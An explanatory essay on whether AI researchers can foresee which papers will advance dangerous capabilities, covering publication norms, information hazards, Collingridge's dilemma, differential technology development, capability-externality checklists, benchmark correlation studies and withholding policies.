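# Can researchers foresee which of their contributions will drive dangerous AI capability gains?

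## What has to be foreseen, and why it matters

AI researchers must decide whether to publish their finished work, and in how much detail. The decision is usually easy because most research threatens nobody. But some results bring a capability gain, which is an improvement in what AI systems can do or in how cheaply developers can make them do it. Some of these gains bring dangerous capabilities closer, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm through misuse or loss of control, such as advanced cyberattack or automated AI research. Proposals to hold back risky papers, or to slow some lines of research and speed up others, assume that somebody can tell in advance which work will bring dangerous capabilities closer, but it is disputed whether anybody can.

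Researchers who do not want to make AI more capable also face this problem. Safety research can have a capabilities externality, which is a capability gain that arises as a side effect of work done for another purpose. For instance, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully probably also makes it more useful to criminals.

Authors already make these decisions, and not obviously on the basis of forecasts. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) covers 54 papers on language-model agents that carry out cyberattacks autonomously. In 31 of them, the authors acknowledged that the work was dual-use, meaning useful for harm as well as for good. Authors withheld their source code or prompts in 27 of the 54. They released their material more often when they had acknowledged dual use (19 of 31 papers) than when they had not (8 of 23), so they do not seem to have withheld it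 out of worry about misuse.

There are also publication norms, which are shared rules or customs about what research to publish, when, in how much detail and to whom. The *Code of Ethics* of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, calls for safeguards on the release of models with a high risk of misuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) goes much further and proposes that high-risk organisations submit their results to a verification authority before publication. Both rules depend on an author or official being able to recognise a risky result when they see it.

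### Four forecasts behind one decision

Suppose a researcher finds a training method that makes a small language model better at planning long tasks. To know whether publishing the method would do harm, the researcher needs four separate forecasts.

One thing researchers have to foresee is whether a method will work outside the experiments in the paper. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a model a thousand times larger, or may help it far more. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* concedes, in a passage on testing finished models, that the field lacks a strong basis for predicting how the inputs to AI development affect the resulting capabilities. This is awkward for its proposal, which includes pre-publication review, because reviewers would have to make roughly that prediction.

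Researchers also have to foresee whether anyone will build on the result. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) breaks this question down for attackers, though much of the breakdown also applies to rival laboratories. Readers have to notice the paper and understand it, and it has to contain enough for them to act on. Some results are close to a complete recipe, while others are useless without heavy investment and much more know-how. On this account, the people who gain most are those who can apply the result but could not have discovered it themselves.

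Whether the outcome is dangerous depends partly on what defenders can do about it, which is why Shevlane and Dafoe compare AI with other fields. A software company can often patch a flaw within weeks and update its users' software automatically, so publishing the flaw tends to help defence, at least once the company has had some warning. By contrast, in 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace all the locks in the system. An AI researcher has to guess which of these cases a result will resemble, often before anyone has built the system that would do the harm.

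Much of the current argument is about models rather than papers. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that staff at both companies worry about releasing their strongest systems. They can at least run the model and watch what it does, whereas someone who publishes a training method has to think about models that other people will build with it, perhaps years later.

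Researchers would lastly have to forecast the counterfactual delay, which is how much later a result would become available if they withheld it. In February 2019 OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2, a language model, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version, partly to show that a malicious actor could do the same.

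*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this by assuming that each kind of actor finds a substitute for a withheld AI model at a constant rate λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. For illustration, Commey assumes rates of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Compared with withholding, immediate release raises an actor's chance of having the capability after *t* years by $e^{-\lambda t}$. At one year, the increase is about 39 percentage points for the adversaries and 50 for the defenders, so withholding reduces the defenders' access more than the adversaries'. For opportunistic attackers who have no other route, however, release adds nearly the full 100 points. Commey does not conclude that release is the better policy. Withholding a paper would likewise delay some groups of readers longer than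 others.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that this forecast should include the chance that attackers would discover the result independently, but not the chance that another group will soon publish it. Instead of considering what other groups will publish, they argue, researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. This is a good rule for a conference or a large laboratory, whose policy others may copy. It is less convincing for a lone author whose rivals have agreed to nothing, because staying silent may delay the result by only a few weeks and ruin the author's career.

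Withholding prevents harm only if all four forecasts come out the bad way, and so the probabilities multiply:

P(withholding averts harm) = P(method generalises) × P(others build on it) × P(the outcome is dangerous) × P(nobody else would have published it soon)

Each probability here assumes that the ones before it came true. A researcher who puts each at 80% arrives at 41% for the whole, and one who puts each at 50% arrives at 6%. It is therefore possible to be fairly confident at every step and still more likely wrong than right about the result. (A 6% chance of averting a catastrophe may of course be worth a lot.)

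### Single papers and kinds of research

Paper-level foresight means knowing in advance that a particular result will matter. Class-level foresight means knowing in advance that a kind of research is likely to produce results that matter, without knowing which ones.

In 2017 Google researchers published the paper that introduced the Transformer, the neural-network design on which today's large language models are built. Paper-level foresight would have meant recognising in 2017 that this paper, rather than similar ones, would have such consequences. By April 2025 its importance was obvious. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," a DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times, in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). The researcher was speaking in hindsight, so the remark is little evidence of what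 they would have predicted eight years earlier.

The same report described DeepMind's new six-month embargo on "strategic" papers related to generative AI, a policy that relies on class-level foresight. The company only has to believe that most of the important papers will fall in that category, without knowing which ones they will be. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) makes clear that the motive was commercial, but a policy aimed at safety would need the same kind of judgement. Such an embargo also delays every unimportant paper in the category.

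### Why studies count citations, and what the counts miss

No one has recorded how much danger each of several hundred thousand papers contributed, so studies of foresight usually measure citation impact, which is how often later papers cite a paper. Citations are easy to count, have dates, and exist for almost every field. According to *Citation Statistics* (2009), this use of the word "impact" dates to a short 1955 paper in which Eugene Garfield promoted the idea of a citation index. The reasoning for counting citations is that a citation acknowledges an intellectual debt. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) points out that if most citations did this, judging the impact of research would come down to counting.

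Many citations have other purposes, such as persuading readers, relating the work to other research, or satisfying a reviewer. In one of the surveys that *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019) collects, "general background" was the most common reason for citing, at 37%, while "methods and data" accounted for 13%. The 13% figure is more relevant here, since a paper that makes AI more capable usually does so by giving others a method or a dataset.

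A paper's influence can therefore differ from its effect on capability. A survey article or a much-disputed claim can receive thousands of citations without improving any system. An engineering trick that every laboratory uses may receive few, and outsiders cannot cite a result that stays inside a company. Embargoes like DeepMind's make this worse because they delay or prevent publication of the very papers that insiders think most valuable.

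Researchers who foresee a capability gain would also need to foresee whether it will be dangerous. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes assessing a system's dangerous abilities from assessing its propensities, meaning its tendencies to use those abilities, and an estimate of likely harm needs both. It adds that developers often discover unexpected capabilities and propensities only after they have built and deployed a system. Most capability gains are also useful to ordinary people, so even a complete and accurate list of the papers that advanced AI would be a poor guide to which ones to hold back.

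These gaps limit what a study of citations can establish. Forecasters who predict citations well have shown skill at one of the four forecasts, uptake, but may lack skill at the other three. Poor predictions would be some evidence against paper-level foresight in general, though not conclusive, because danger might be easier to recognise than popularity. For example, a recipe for a pathogen looks alarming even if few people go on to cite it.

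### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Differential technological development is the policy idea that relies most on foresight. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, in a passage reproduced and annotated in Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). Bostrom was pessimistic about bans because somebody will probably develop any technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential. But people can influence the rate of development, and perhaps the sequence, so he argued that they should try to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that would mean promoting vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

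The definition concerns whole technologies, so class-level foresight would be enough to act on it, but even that can be hard to achieve. In the same passage, Bostrom listed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth promoting because he thought it would help against other risks such as nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now class it that way. He adds other cases on which informed people disagree. A missile shield, for example, looks defensive but might make a first strike more tempting. Later defenders of differential development have refined the idea, but sorting technologies into protective and dangerous still means forecasting how people will use them.

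For the single publication, the relevant concept is the information hazard. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines it as a risk from the actual or potential spread of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". False information can do damage too, but Bostrom sets it aside. He separates several ways in which information carries risk, three of which bear on research papers:

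- A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The trained weights of a dangerous AI model would be a comparable case.
- An idea hazard lies in the general idea, even without details. Sometimes the bare demonstration that a thing is possible is enough to set a capable group to work on it.
- An attention hazard arises when someone draws notice to a potent possibility that is already public, and so spares an adversary the search.

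Publication is rarely all or nothing, and these distinctions show what partial disclosure can and can't achieve. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) includes a delayed-release tier, in which researchers announce a result and its rationale immediately but withhold the code and other artefacts for a time. This addresses a data hazard but does little about an idea hazard, because the announcement itself reveals the idea. Complete secrecy also has risks. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices the secrecy may infer that the information is valuable.

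### Collingridge's dilemma

The general problem is older than the worry about AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that society can easily steer a technology in its early stages but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but impossible to foresee smog or leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see these problems, cars were hard to change because too many other things depended on them as they were.

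Collingridge thought better prediction was a hopeless remedy. He advised preferring corrigible decisions, meaning those where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it easily. For research papers, this favours delay, because an author can publish a withheld paper later but cannot make readers forget a published one.

Corrigibility still requires some foresight. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objected that corrigibility takes money and time, and that nobody can decide how much of it to seek without some idea of how bad the mistakes are likely to be. An author who delays a paper gives up credit and deprives others of a useful result, so choosing a sensible delay depends on the forecast that the delay was supposed to replace. Croy argued that prediction comes in degrees. The electric car was in a way new in 1990, but people could say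 far more about its consequences than anyone could have said about the car's in 1908. Genus and Stirling find a related idea in Collingridge himself, close to class-level foresight, that knowledge about a class of similar decisions can help people avoid big mistakes even when they lack knowledge of the particular technology.

The dilemma is more severe for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds the tension real but far from absolute. Regulators have done well when a new technology caused harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a new factory process that emits known chemicals. They have struggled with diffuse, weakly defined capabilities, and much AI research is of this kind. A reviewer can trace how a tool for breaking into computers would cause harm, but a better general method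 for training models has no single route to harm, so its dangers are probably harder to judge.

### How to score a forecast

If foresight comes in degrees, we need a way to measure how much a forecaster has. Suppose a conference has 10,000 papers, 20 of which will contribute to a dangerous capability. The base rate, the share of all papers that will contribute, is then 0.2%. A reviewer who never flags anything would be right about 99.8% of the papers but would identify none of the 20, so the percentage of correct judgements is a bad measure of foresight.

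Precision and recall are better measures. Precision is the share of flagged papers that are important, and recall is the share of important papers that are flagged. Suppose the reviewers flag 100 papers, including 10 of the 20 that matter. Their precision is 10% and their recall is 50%. If they instead flagged 1,000 papers and caught 18 of the 20, recall would rise to 90% but precision would fall to 1.8%. With a base rate this low, even skilled reviewers will raise mostly false alarms.

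Whether precision or recall matters more depends on what happens to a flagged paper. If a colleague only takes a second look, low precision is tolerable. If the paper is never published, suppressing 982 papers needlessly and 18 justifiably is a very bad trade-off unless the harm prevented is enormous. Recall is also hard to compute because it requires a full list of the papers that mattered. Nobody has such a list for dangerous capabilities, which is one more reason researchers fall back on citations.

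## The view that risky work can be flagged in advance

People who think risky work can be flagged in advance mostly make two claims, neither of which requires picking the next Transformer paper out of a year's submissions. The first is that people can often see early on which kinds of technology will be dangerous. The second is that an author can measure, before publishing a method, whether it makes models more capable.

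### Risk-sensitive innovation

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) give the fullest general argument in *Differential technology development*. They take up Bostrom's idea of changing the order in which technologies arrive and ask when this would be possible in practice. Policymakers would need to anticipate or identify a technology's impacts and be able to speed it up or slow it down relative to others. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are "sometimes viable". They present the approach as one way of generating policy options, which then need a broader assessment. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024), renames the idea but keeps both requirements.

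Their model case is climate policy. Funders kept investing in low-emission energy while it was still uncompetitive, partly because they expected it to replace fossil fuels. Sandberg, one of the five authors, writes in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter partly based on the same paper, that the price of a solar module has since fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total shipped. Funders needed only class-level foresight, meaning they had to know that a cheap substitute for coal would help but not which paper on solar cells would matter.

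To use the approach elsewhere, policymakers have to sort technologies by their effect on risk. *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, the authors' own summary, contrasts risk-increasing technologies with three kinds that reduce risk. Safety technologies modify the risky technology, as carbon capture does with a coal plant. Defensive technologies reduce its harm without modifying it, as a vaccine does with a virus. Substitutes provide the same benefit at less risk. Side effects complicate this sorting. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post about the preprint, gives the example of large cars, which protect the people inside them but endanger people in smaller cars.

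Sandberg describes three circumstances in which people can usually anticipate effects well enough to act:

- The danger follows from what defines the technology. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so people could foresee how destructive a nuclear bomb would be long before anyone had built one.
- The technology improves in small steps, so people can extrapolate from earlier versions. Sandberg thought it very foreseeable that large language models would enable new scams, simply by scaling up what earlier language software could do.
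- The technology spreads slowly, or under control, so people can watch its effects and respond, as they did with car safety.

AI research meets these conditions unevenly. A tool for breaking into computers meets the first, but a general training method does not. Other laboratories can also try a training method within days once it is online. Sandberg concedes that evaluation is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and often mixed.

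Sandberg also reports some bad failures. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev, working in the Soviet Union, studied surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors, whose job was to spot such results, saw no reason to keep the work out of the open literature, even in the middle of the Cold War. American engineers later used a translation of it in their stealth bomber project. Sandberg concludes that anticipation is often unreliable but sometimes possible. That seems right, though it leaves open how often anticipation works. He chose his cases to illustrate a point, so nobody can calculate precision or recall from them.

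The other requirement, control over timing, is also hard to meet for research papers. Sandberg's review of past bans suggests that they work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single body decides. A training method usually meets none of these conditions. The preprint contains a similar concession, quoted in *Thinking Out Loud*, that delaying a technology "may be difficult" unless one actor or a few coordinating actors lead it. The largest AI training runs fit these conditions better because only a handful of companies can afford them.

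### Choosing what to speed up

In 2026 several people argued for applying the idea within AI, by speeding up some capabilities ahead of others. One such proposal is Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a note the research group describes as work in progress. Most plans for an international AI project would bring all frontier development under its control. Forethought would give the project a monopoly only on training runs that are both above a computing threshold and aimed at particular abilities. The main one is automating AI research or chip design, because Forethought expects progress to become extremely fast once AI can do all of that work. Others include helping to make engineered pathogens.

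Companies could build everything else, and governments would pay for the capabilities that help society cope with rapid change. Forethought's list includes AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, negotiating agreements and teaching decision-makers about new developments. Governments could offer grants and prizes, or promise in advance to buy access to a system that meets a given standard.

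This plan requires much less foresight than a review of papers would, because inspectors would audit a model's capabilities at intervals during training and could observe some of what a reviewer would have to predict. One reader objected that it would be hard to draw a clear line around AI that can do AI research. The note compares the rule to laws against fraud, which work even though no statute lists every kind of fraud.

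That comparison is only a partial answer, because people rarely commit fraud by accident, whereas a company could build a model that is good at AI research without trying to. Every developer wants its models to program and reason well, and those skills carry over to AI research. Forethought also acknowledges that its rules might miss a dangerous capability and that third parties might retrain a permitted model to do prohibited things.

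Other participants in the 2026 debate want to speed up the skills that AI systems would need for safety research, such as philosophical reasoning and good judgement on questions whose answers nobody can check. Critics reply that these are also the skills AI systems lack for ordinary AI research. They point to the instruction "let's think step by step", which looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers. They say it helped lead to today's reasoning models. Defenders answer that AI companies already train hard on general skills, so a small outside group would add little. They also expect a dataset of philosophical arguments to transfer poorly to engineering, though they accept that a new training technique often transfers well. If they are right, the side effects of a narrow dataset should be easier to judge than those of a technique.

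Sandberg gives a reason to think that choosing what to speed up takes less foresight than choosing what to hold back. He starts from the unilateralist's curse, which is that when any one of many actors can take a harmful step alone, the chance that someone takes it by mistake grows with their number. Suppose that 20 laboratories could each publish a dangerous method, and that each has a 95% chance of recognising the danger. If they judge independently, the chance that none of them publishes is 36% ($0.95^{20}$). Suppose instead that 20 funders could each pay for a protective technology, and that each has a 20% chance of seeing its value. The chance that at least one pays for it is 99% ($1 - 0.8^{20}$).

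But this comparison assumes that the second technology is protective. If each of the 20 funders has a 5% chance of mistaking a dangerous technology for a protective one, the chance that somebody funds it is 64%. Speeding things up requires fewer people to be right, but those who act still have to know whether the technology will do good or harm. They are most likely to know this when the protective effect is narrow and direct, as in Sandberg's example of encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Mature quantum computers would break nearly all current encryption, so organisations are racing to put replacements in place first. It is hard to see how the replacements could make quantum computers more dangerous.

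### A checklist and a measurement

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) offers a procedure for individual projects. It is meant for safety researchers who want to reduce existential risks (those that could permanently curtail humanity's potential) and who worry about capabilities externalities. These are side effects of safety work that improve general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks and reasoning on typical problems.

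Hendrycks and Mazeika are concerned that a researcher can improve a safety score either by making the model safer without changing its general ability or by making it more capable overall. For example, a model can become more truthful by knowing more, by being better calibrated (so that its confidence matches how often it is right) or by being more honest. Knowing more is a capability gain, so they recommend working on calibration and honesty.

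Their checklist has 15 questions. The first eight ask how the work would reduce risk and whether it would still matter for advanced systems. For example, authors say whether their findings are highly sensitive to the settings of the experiment, and whether the method sacrifices so much performance that competitive pressure would count against it. The last question invites any remaining uncertainties. The six in between deal with the balance between safety and capabilities:

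- How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities? Authors should consider saying what would change their minds.
- How might the work hasten general capabilities or existential risks? This makes authors argue against themselves.
- Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually study? A yes suggests a clear externality.
- Does it help research towards any of a long list of general goals, such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning and following clear instructions? A yes here suggests the same.
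- Among people, does general cognitive ability or level of education strongly predict the skill in question? If so, training a model in it may make the model more capable in general.
- Does the work advance safety along with, or by means of, other capabilities? Hendrycks and Mazeika think this unnecessary, since rapid progress has already given safety researchers plenty to work on.

Hendrycks and Mazeika stress that no single answer on the checklist is decisive. The question about general goals is so broad that the answer would probably be yes for a large share of machine-learning papers, including most of the harmless ones. The checklist would therefore have high recall and low precision, which suits a first screening. The questions can also catch real problems early. In the same 2022 paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that training language models on human preferences would have predictable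 capabilities externalities, because users prefer smarter models.

After completing the checklist, researchers measure how much their method advances the safety goal. They then measure its effect on something that tracks general capability, such as a model's score in Atari video games or its accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the example of anomaly detection, which alerts an operator when a model receives an input unlike those it was trained on. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen anomaly as more unusual than a randomly chosen normal input. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector gives 100%. They plot this score against ImageNet accuracy for ordinary image models and find that more accurate models tend to detect anomalies better. A researcher can therefore report better anomaly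 detection just by training a more accurate model, without making it any safer than ordinary progress would have. The plot also shows that researchers can improve detection without a substantial gain in accuracy.

Hendrycks and Mazeika give no formula, but one way to express the comparison is:

differential safety gain = ΔS − bΔC

Here ΔS is the change in the safety score, ΔC is the change in the capability score, and b is the number of points of safety that usually come with each point of capability. In a made-up example where b is 0.5, a method that adds 10 points of accuracy and 5 points of AUROC has a differential gain of 5 − 0.5 × 10 = 0, while one that adds 1 point of accuracy and 5 of AUROC has a gain of 4.5. A method with a large gain can still have a large externality, since one that added 10 points of accuracy and 20 of AUROC would score 15. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore advise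 more cautious researchers to look for methods that barely change general capability.

### Which safety goals track general capability

Two years later, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), including Hendrycks and Mazeika, extended the measurement from single methods to safety benchmarks, the standard tests the field uses to judge its progress. In *Safetywashing*, they asked how many of these benchmarks mostly measure general capability. The title refers to presenting a capability gain as an advance in safety.

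They began with a table of scores, one row per model and one column per capability benchmark. For language models they used 12 benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning, and they rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then found the table's first principal component, which is the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. A model's capability score is its weighted total:

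capability score of model i = Σⱼ Bᵢⱼwⱼ

Bᵢⱼ is the rescaled score of model i on benchmark j, and wⱼ is that benchmark's weight. This single capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. Finally, Ren and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 100% when the models rank in the same order on both, and close to zero when the two orders are unrelated.

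For comparison, they noted a correlation of 81.5% between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college-entrance exams designed to measure similar things. Their capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and they treated anything below 40% as low. MT-Bench, a conversation test that developers used as a measure of alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7% with general capability. For Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the correlation was 62.1%. By this measure, both tests were hard to distinguish from ordinary capability benchmarks.

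Ren and colleagues also found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would be uncorrelated with capability. For each area of research, they gave plausible verbal arguments on both sides and concluded that such arguments were an unreliable guide. This weakens the checklist, which consists mostly of such verbal judgements, and strengthens the case for measuring. It also counts against confident predictions about whole classes of research, since the researchers were judging areas rather than single papers.

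The percentages describe openly available models from 2024, which much stronger systems have since overtaken. The sample also ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to models more than a hundred times larger. Such a wide range tends to raise correlations, so the figures among today's leading models could be quite different. However, the method is easy to repeat with new models, and Ren and colleagues recommend that everyone who creates a safety benchmark report its correlation.

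A correlation across models is also weak evidence about any particular method. A developer might raise a model's Chatbot Arena score by making its answers friendlier, without improving its general ability. A researcher pursuing a goal that correlates weakly with general ability might still invent a technique that makes models more capable. Only the before-and-after test that Hendrycks and Mazeika propose would detect either case.

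### What a test at publication misses

Even that test measures only a method's immediate effect in the models it was tried on. It partly helps with the first of the four forecasts behind a decision to publish, whether the method will work elsewhere, but not with the other three.

The gap is widest for research that changes no model, such as interpretability research, which studies how a trained network arrives at its outputs. A typical interpretability paper would have an externality of zero on the before-and-after test because the model stays the same. Yet somebody may use the new understanding to design a better network, as the designers of the H3 architecture did. The checklist does better because its question about hastening general capabilities covers indirect effects, but the answer depends on how well authors can foresee those effects, and authors who want to publish have a reason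 not to look hard for them.

In 2023 Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two AI safety researchers, thought there was no general answer to whether interpretability work should be public. They proposed that researchers judge case by case how much a result would advance alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, compared with how much it would advance capabilities. They recommended publishing widely if the potential for capability gains is low, and first showing the work to a small number of trusted people and organisations if it is high.

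Hobbhahn and Chan did not think interpretability research had done much harm so far, because most capability gains had come from high-level insights and trial and error, and very few from detailed study of particular networks. But they warned that interpretability may have been harmless only because it was too primitive to be useful, and that a small number of publication decisions will probably account for most of its impact. Publishing several minor results without incident is therefore little evidence that publishing a major one is safe.

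Hobbhahn and Chan's own analysis makes the rule hard to apply. They thought it likely that a result's usefulness for capabilities is proportional to its usefulness for alignment, since both come from understanding the network better. If the two were exactly proportional, their ratio would be the same for every paper, so it could not show which papers to publish and which to hold back. Papers would differ only in how large both effects were. Researchers could still try to notice when a result is unusually important, but that requires foresight about individual papers, and Hobbhahn and Chan admit that the balance of effects is often hard to predict.

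The interpretability researchers they consulted disagreed about how much of this anyone should attempt. One thought authors should ask whether a result would directly help capabilities researchers, but considered indirect effects too hard to track. That limit is sensible, but it leaves out cases like H3, where the gain came from what other people did with the finding.

### Review before publication

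Authors have an interest in publishing, so several proposals would have somebody else judge the risks of their work. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) suggested that the field explore "pre-publication risk assessment in technical areas of special concern". It also suggested licensing arrangements, in which a central provider controls access to a system, and sharing results preferentially with people who would handle them safely.

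Reviewing papers in "areas of special concern" sensibly splits the work into two steps. Somebody first decides which areas need review, which requires only foresight about classes of research, and reviewers then examine the papers in those areas one at a time. Brundage and colleagues also kept their forecasts manageable by considering only deliberate misuse of technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years.

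Their choice of areas has held up fairly well. They expected automated hacking, among other threats, and researchers have since built many AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. This is decent evidence that experts can identify a dangerous use some years ahead. But the agents run on general-purpose language models that other researchers built for other reasons, so a reviewer who screened only security papers would have missed much of what made the agents possible.

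In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, recommended that research leaders consider a project's downstream consequences early on, and that conferences set up a separate process for evaluating papers that raise concerns about risk. Early review faces Collingridge's dilemma on the scale of a single project, because the team can still change direction easily but knows least about what it will find.

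By 2026 none of these proposals had become a general rule. NeurIPS has its code of ethics and DeepMind has its embargo, but outside review remains a proposal. In the debate over speeding up selected capabilities, one critic asked researchers to invite public criticism of their idea before starting dual-use work, unless the idea was too dangerous to share, and to commit in advance to a policy for handling any dangerous information they found. Researchers could do both without any authority.

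## Two opposite responses to poor foresight: restrict broadly or publish freely

Reviewing papers one at a time only works if somebody can recognise the risky ones. Two groups doubt that anybody can, but draw opposite conclusions. One would keep a whole body of research private, or stop it, because any part of it might turn out to be dangerous. The other would publish nearly everything and deal with the risk later, for instance through rules on how companies deploy AI and better defences against misuse.

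### Private by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published theoretical work on AI alignment for years before deciding to keep most of its new results private. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) announced that results would stay internal "unless there is an explicit decision to release those results", usually because MIRI expects their release to have a specific safety benefit.

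MIRI described its work as deconfusion, which means turning a vague problem into one that can be stated precisely. It did not know what else such work might lead to. A success might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds to show how large the rounding error can be. Interval arithmetic makes results more trustworthy but does not make computers faster, so publishing something like it would be safe. Or a success might resemble probability theory, which was central to the discovery of machine learning even though a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking much about probability. MIRI thought it very hard to predict "which other ideas a given insight may unlock", and concluded that releases should be slow, perhaps very slow.

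MIRI also wanted privacy to help its researchers think, a reason that does not depend on whether its fears were justified. The researchers had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they could have an idea first and judge its safety later. The only evidence for this is their own reports, but it seems plausible.

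MIRI expected that the policy would make recruitment and fundraising harder and that outsiders would correct fewer mistakes. The longer a result stayed private, the more likely it was that someone else would spend time rediscovering it.

The policy in effect requires researchers to forecast a result's benefits instead of its harms. A researcher who foresees neither would ordinarily publish, but at MIRI would withhold the result. Yet if nobody can tell which ideas an insight will lead to, researchers will also miss many of its uses for safety. The policy therefore makes sense only if the unforeseen harms outweigh the unforeseen benefits. MIRI granted that its theories posed less danger if deep learning was already close to human-level AI, because the theories would then have little time to influence AI development. Deep learning has produced most of the progress since 2018, which suggests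 that the danger was smaller than MIRI feared. Outsiders can't check this because they haven't seen the withheld results.

### Closing a field once it starts to work

In 2023 Nate Soares of MIRI made a more limited proposal in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. Soares supported interpretability research and guessed that it was not yet close to insights that would make AI much more capable. He thought the field needed to grow, which secrecy would hinder. But he expected that a field successful enough to matter would start "stumbling across serious capabilities improvements before it saves us", and that its researchers would need to stop publishing openly before then. They could still share results within a network of people at different organisations who had promised not to use them to advance capabilities. He considered it much more important to stop open publication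 of research aimed directly at capabilities.

This takes less foresight than judging every paper, because researchers only have to notice when their field has begun to produce powerful results. But the result that alerts them may already be published.

One reader replied that the harm from secrecy depends on how interpretability will succeed. If it takes one big insight, a small closed group might find it. But if interpretability improves as cars and software libraries did, through thousands of small changes by users, secrecy could prevent it from ever becoming useful. That reader would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone who trained a model could look inside it. Another reader worried that if cautious researchers stop publishing, the most visible work will come from people who see little danger.

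### The case against speeding things up

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, is about safety researchers who advance capabilities on purpose. Conjecture assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, has more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe if its goals are not aligned with ours. It argues that anyone who believes this should regard speeding up public progress towards AGI as bad unless the case for doing so is overwhelming.

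One common defence is that somebody else would soon have done the same work, as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said of training models on human feedback. Conjecture answers that few researchers were at the cutting edge, so an idea that looks obvious to one of them may not occur to the others for years. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, the "let's think step by step" technique, which for a few years hardly anyone knew outside a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game. Once the technique became widely known, laboratories trained their models to use it.

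Conjecture also argues that a small gain made early has large effects later because progress is roughly exponential. This is only partly right. Suppose capability grows as $C(t) = C_0e^{gt}$ and a new result multiplies it by $1 + a$. The field then reaches any given level of capability sooner by

time gained = ln(1 + a) / g

If capability doubles every year, so that g = ln 2, a 10% improvement brings every later level forward by 0.14 years, or about seven weeks. Safety researchers lose the same seven weeks whether the improvement comes early or late, even though the gap in capability widens over time. They would lose more time to an early result only if it also raised the growth rate, for example by attracting investment.

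The same calculation supports another of Conjecture's points, that small accelerations add up if every safety researcher excuses their own. Twenty improvements of 10% would bring AI progress forward by 2.75 years.

Conjecture's last argument is that advances in capability bring money, prestige and publications, which biases people towards finding plausible justifications for them more quickly than objections. That is a good reason to distrust researchers' forecasts about their own work. But demanding an overwhelming case is reasonable only for work meant to advance capabilities. If researchers applied the same standard to work that could advance capabilities as a side effect, they would have to abandon a large part of safety research.

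### Making restraint compulsory

Voluntary restraint does not stop researchers who disagree with it. MIRI shifted its focus to policy and communications in 2023, and its technical governance team has since worked on international restrictions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the team's research agenda, favours building the capacity for a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI until the field can justify confidence that resuming is safe. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) includes a proposal to "ban specific lines of algorithmic research deemed too dangerous or destabilizing".

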